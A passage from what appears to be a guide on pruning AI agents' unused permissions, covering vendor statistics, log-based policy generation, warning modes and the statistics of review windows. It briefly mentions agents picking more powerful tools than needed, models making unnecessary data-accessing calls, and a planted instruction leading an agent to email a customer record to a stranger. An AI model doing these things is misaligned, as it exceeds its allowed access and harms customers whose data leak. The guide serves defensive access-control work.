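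All four companies had a commercial interest in the subject. Palo Alto Networks sells cloud security software, and Microsoft ends its report by inviting readers to try its product for finding unused permissions. Oso sells permission controls for agents (Oso, *The 96% Blind Spot*, 2026), and Cyera sells a security platform for AI.

Other recent figures add less than they seem to. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) again gives 99 per cent of more than 680,000 identities, apparently repeating the 2022 measurement. The 96 per cent figure in Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026) is the share of survey respondents who said people had far more access than their jobs required. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, is more relevant to agents. It reports that 18 per cent of organisations had roles that AWS's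 AI services could assume and that carried seriously excessive permissions.

Oso warns that an agent with an employee's account gets all the permissions the employee never uses, and may start using them. Its data cover people, so they can't show how often agents do this. The concern is plausible because, in a test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, several agents often chose a more powerful tool than they needed.

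### Pruning an agent's permissions

To reduce an agent's permissions, a team logs the agent's calls, chooses a period to examine and proposes which permissions to remove. It then tests the proposals in a warning mode before enforcing them, and keeps a quick way to restore any permission the agent turns out to need.

The log should record the agent, tool, arguments and task for every call, and the rule that allowed or refused it. Counting only how often each rule matches can hide unused permissions. If one wildcard allows the shop's whole ticketing connector, that rule will look busy every day, even if the agent has never called `export_tickets`. The team also needs to log refused calls, because they may be the only sign that an agent needs a tool the policy blocks. Oso recommends logging from the first day, starting the agent with read-only access and using the log to decide what else it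 needs.

The less regular the work, the longer the period the log has to cover. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, studied 16 months of AWS logs from one software company. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the whole period, so a policy based on one month would probably have blocked much of the later work. Sanders and Yue left out automated programs, which behaved far more consistently, because generating accurate policies for them was easy. An agent that only answers refund requests may resemble those programs, but one that takes varied requests from staff is probably more like a person.

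D'Antoni and colleagues got good results with three months of logs for 11 roles at AWS. Their software takes an existing policy P and the set U of requests in the log, then looks for the strictest readable policy P′ such that

U ⊆ A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is again the set of requests that P allows. The new policy allows everything in the log and nothing that the old one refused. In their example, teaching assistants have a policy with `s3:Get*` for all of a course's files. The software narrows it to `s3:GetObject` for the autumn term's folder, because the assistants used no other "Get" action and no other folder. They can still open a new student's work in that folder, which a policy listing only the files in the log would have blocked.

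On average, the software removed 76 per cent of the actions each role could perform. To test whether the new policies were too strict, the team built them from the first part of each log and checked them against the rest. The first 5 per cent of requests was enough to build a policy for six roles, and the first half was enough for all 11. But for one role, a policy based on the first 10 per cent allowed only 62 per cent of all requests, because the early entries came from setting up resources that the role later stopped using. An agent's first weeks may also not reflect its later use.

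Cloud providers already offer software that proposes removals. AWS's *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer* explains that the analyzer can generate a policy from the actions an identity has used. AWS (2024) announced that the analyzer could also recommend a narrower version of an existing policy. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* points out that the analyzer doesn't remove anything, and describes this as AWS's deliberate choice. Sonrai sells a competing approach, but leaving the decision to a person is sensible. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the analyzer regularly and warns that a generated policy may be too strict.

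D'Antoni and colleagues also tried leaving the old policy in place and adding a rule that denies the unused actions. Their first version denied every action for all six roles in the test, because the names of the unused actions had no common part and the software fell back on a wildcard. A more precise version reduced the permitted actions by 57 per cent. But like any deny list, the added rule won't cover actions that AWS introduces later, so it is safer to replace a wildcard such as `s3:*` with the actions the identity needs. The shop should likewise replace a wildcard for its ticketing connector with the names of the tools its agent uses.

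In warning mode, the old permissions still apply, but the software records each call that the new policy would refuse. AWS's log-only setting for agent rules can do this. If a warning appears, the team can correct the new policy before it interrupts anyone's work. AWS's ordinary cloud policies can only allow or deny a request, but an agent policy can also require a person's approval. The shop could change an unused permission from "allow" to "ask" before denying it. Since the agent has hardly used the tool, the extra prompts should be rare enough for someone to read them properly.

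When the shop enforces the removal, it should save the old rule and name someone who can restore it. Otherwise, someone in a hurry might bring back the whole connector to fix one missing tool. The shop should restore access to only that tool and record in the rule why it's needed, so nobody removes it again at the next review.

Pruning has to continue as the log grows. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) points out that an organisation has to repeat the whole process periodically, which takes programming skill as well as time. For agents, disconnecting an unused tool has the further benefit of removing it from the review backlog. The shop's backlog grows by two tools a week. If nobody uses those tools and the shop disconnects each one after 60 days, the backlog levels off at about 17.

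### A quarterly report that looks unused

Suppose the shop has a reporting agent with a tool called `quarterly_report`, which compiles sales figures for the accountant. The agent calls it on the first day of January, April, July and October. On 10 June, the staff look for tools that the agent hasn't called in 60 days. That period starts on 11 April, so it excludes the 1 April call and the tool looks unused.

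They put the removal into warning mode for two weeks. No warning appears, and on 24 June they remove the permission. On 1 July the report fails.

A 60-day window would miss this tool at 34 per cent of possible review dates, because a quarter has about 91 days and the last run is outside the window for 31 of them. The warning period helps, but only if it continues until the next run. If the tool runs every T days, the window covers w days and the warning period lasts v days, the team is certain to see a run when

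w + v ≥ T

Here w + v is 74 days, so a review on any of the other 17 days in each quarter (19 per cent) would still lead to a wrong removal. Extending the warning period to 31 days would prevent this.

Tools with no fixed schedule are harder. If the shop needs a tool four times a year on average, but at random, the chance of seeing no use in w days is e^(−4w/365). The table compares this with the quarterly report, without a warning period:

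| Window | Quarterly report looks unused | Tool with four random uses a year looks unused |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 67% | 72% |
| 60 days | 34% | 52% |
| 90 days | 1% | 37% |
| 180 days | 0% | 14% |

A longer window reduces these mistakes but keeps unnecessary permissions in place longer. The shop could set the window based on how much harm each tool can do. Permission to look up opening hours can go unused for a year without much risk. A refund tool could change to "ask" after 30 days without a call, as long as someone is available to answer the prompt. If the quarterly report runs overnight, "ask" would delay it until morning, which the accountant can probably tolerate.

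The simplest protection is to ask the tool's owner before removing it. The head of finance would know that `quarterly_report` runs in July and could mark it as an exception until someone reviews the reporting process. An owner may say that every tool is essential, so for a risky one the shop should ask which task needs it and when that task will next run.

### Why use doesn't prove that a permission is proper

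Let N be the set of calls that the shop wants its agent to be able to make, and U the set of calls the agent has made. A policy based only on the log can go wrong in two ways. It may block calls in N \ U, which the shop wants to allow but the agent hasn't made yet, such as those needed for the July report or for closing accounts after a security breach. It may also keep permitting calls in U \ N, which the agent has made but shouldn't have.

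A longer log reduces the first error but can make the second worse. If a planted instruction once made the agent email a customer record to a stranger, the log contains that call. Software that must allow everything in the log would keep the permission and might extend it to similar addresses. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, which they consider reasonable because companies often test applications privately before release. That assumption doesn't hold for long when an agent reads customers' messages every day.

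Even without an attacker, an agent can fill its log with unnecessary calls, as models often did in the tests by Cao and colleagues. A policy generated from those runs would allow access to the extra data as if the job required it. If an agent searches a manager's mailbox before writing each follow-up email, permission to search the mailbox will look like one of the most important it has.

The team should therefore remove known incidents from the log before generating a policy, and ask the owners to justify the most dangerous permissions that remain, even if they are heavily used. For example, the shop's agent calls `get_tracking` for nearly every missing parcel, so a policy based on its log would keep the tool, even though the carrier now sends customers' addresses to an analytics firm.
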